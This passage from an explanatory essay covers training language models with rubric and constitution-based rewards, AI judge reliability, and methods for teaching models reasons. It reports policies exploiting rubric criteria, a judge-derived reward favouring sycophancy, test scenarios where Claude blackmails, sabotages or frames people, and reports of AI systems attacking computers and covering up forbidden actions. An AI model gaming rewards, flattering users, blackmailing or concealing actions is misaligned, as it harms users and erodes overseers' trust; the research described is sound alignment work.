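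This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train on a rebalanced rubric, and they ran each setting only once. The preference for the original model also comes from AI judges, so it shows that the rubric score and an overall judgement diverged, but not that patients or doctors would share that preference.

Two later studies help explain the result. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found nearly the same imbalance after training on rubrics from the same collection. The policy met 15.0 percentage points more of the presence criteria and 3.2 points fewer of the others. With a reward that also accounted for precision (roughly, how much of an answer's content belongs there), the policy kept almost all of its gain on the presence criteria, and its loss on the others became a gain of 5.7 points.

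The drop in appropriateness seems to come less from length than from adding up separate criteria and training on the total, which encourages the policy to collect points whether or not the answer as a whole suits the question. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a version of the policy that wrote 42% less gave no more appropriate answers. Changing the criteria's weights left appropriateness at 25.3, compared with 54.1 before any training, while a model that simply imitated the example answers supplied with the same rubrics reached 66.3. Rewriting related criteria into larger groups worked better. In blind comparisons with answers limited to the same length, the resulting model beat one trained on the ordinary rubrics in 83% of the decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science.

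Lamparth and colleagues prove that no one can tell from a fixed set of answers whether one bias has replaced another. The proof also covers rubric rewards, so developers who correct a rubric need to check how the policy behaves after the correction.

### How well AI judges agree with people

Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 verdicts on individual criteria. Five AI judges agreed with these people 75% to 86% of the time but made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. The choice of judge therefore affects how strict the standard is. The true agreement may be lower, because the people saw the judges' verdicts and reasons before giving their own.

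Criteria that include the knowledge needed to apply them are somewhat easier to apply consistently. A judge given "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" must work out what is accurate, while a judge given "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" knows what to look for. AI judges agreed with a reference judge at an average kappa of 0.72 on the more explicit criteria and 0.61 on the others, though the second figure is based on only 59 verdicts. It is hard to write criteria this explicit for tact.

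Rao and Callison-Burch found similar differences between criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of human verdicts on individual criteria for college chemistry answers, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels, it labelled factual accuracy correctly 87% of the time. For qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was usually within one step. It recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A judge like that would do little to stop a policy from padding its answers, even if the rubric penalised padding.

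Two AI judges can also reach different conclusions when comparing systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored research reports by three AI systems, they agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. Both ranked Gemini's system above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

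### Sycophancy in a reward based on a constitution

An AI judge can also favour something that its written principles discourage. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours, and used 89 of them. Three open models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS) each ranked candidate responses using the constitution as a guide and scored the same responses on the 89 behaviours. The team then found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings from its scores.

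The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the problem doesn't affect every judge. The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma's rankings favored flattery itself, because the formula has 89 overlapping items and the sycophancy score may have stood in for some other quality. But training a policy on that reward would still have encouraged flattery.

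Because the reward listed sycophancy as a separate item, the team could see the problem and change the weight. To test the result, they asked each trained model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It did the same for written arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some gap remained, partly because the judges' sycophancy scores were imprecise.

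Gaebler and colleagues also deliberately biased the preference labels toward gender-stereotyped job recommendations. The policy picked up this bias from ordinary reward models, but mostly not from the rubric-based reward. The rubric's items recorded whether a response treated people differently by gender, but not which gender it favoured, so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

These results are encouraging, but the training applied little optimization pressure. For each prompt, the model learned to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed set. It remains unclear whether a policy trained with full reinforcement learning would find ways to exploit the 89 items, as the policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments exploited theirs.

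### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

A rubric specifies what the policy should do in the cases it covers. Developers also want the policy to understand why, so that it behaves well in other cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

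The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to weigh the ethics of the situation, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every time but explained its values more often, and training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Since the assistant resisted in both datasets, something in the explanations made the difference. The particular values may have mattered as well as the presence of reasons, because the most effective instruction also told the model to be transparent and to respect rules.

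In another dataset, the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test mostly improved the test score.

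Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, also helped. It cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which written specification they were trained on beforehand. The fine-tuning examples allow more than one interpretation, and the specification seems to guide which one the model adopts.

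How far such training carries over remains uncertain. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is a statement of research priorities, not an experiment, but the team investigates Anthropic's own models. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

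The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training data generalised badly but a few carefully written datasets did better. They say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. Their tests concern serious misconduct by agents, so a model that has learned not to blackmail an engineer may be no better at judging whether Marek wants encouragement or the truth about his coffee kiosk.

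### What people still have to do

The best argument for written criteria is that people can find the faults in them. Mahmoud and colleagues could count how much weight the criteria gave to adding content because they were written in plain language, and Gaebler and colleagues could correct sycophancy by changing one number. A conventional reward model may contain the same biases, but nobody can find them by reading its billions of parameters. Outsiders can also criticize a published constitution, which they can't do with 33,000 unpublished rankings.

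However, a written standard seldom determines what to do when its parts conflict. Claude's constitution calls for both being helpful and avoiding harm. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, all three models became more helpful but also more harmful. Their method lets a developer choose any point along that trade-off, but someone has to decide which point is right. Gaebler and colleagues say that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect.

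Human comparisons also remain in use, often to check or adjust the written standard. Jia and colleagues used about 2,000 of them to improve their judge's general instructions. A program repeatedly added, deleted or changed criteria and kept the versions that made the judge's verdicts match people's choices most often. Anthropic still had a preference model for RLHF, which Kutasov and colleagues tried using to filter the training scenarios. It did worse than a simple AI judge, probably because it wasn't well calibrated for agents facing ethical dilemmas.

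Comparisons can also reveal gaps in a rubric, since people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. If most readers choose the plain note to Dana over the formal one, the developer learns that the rubric is missing something, even if no reader can name it. But if the readers share a bias, such as a liking for agreement, changing the rubric to match their choices will add that bias to the rubric.
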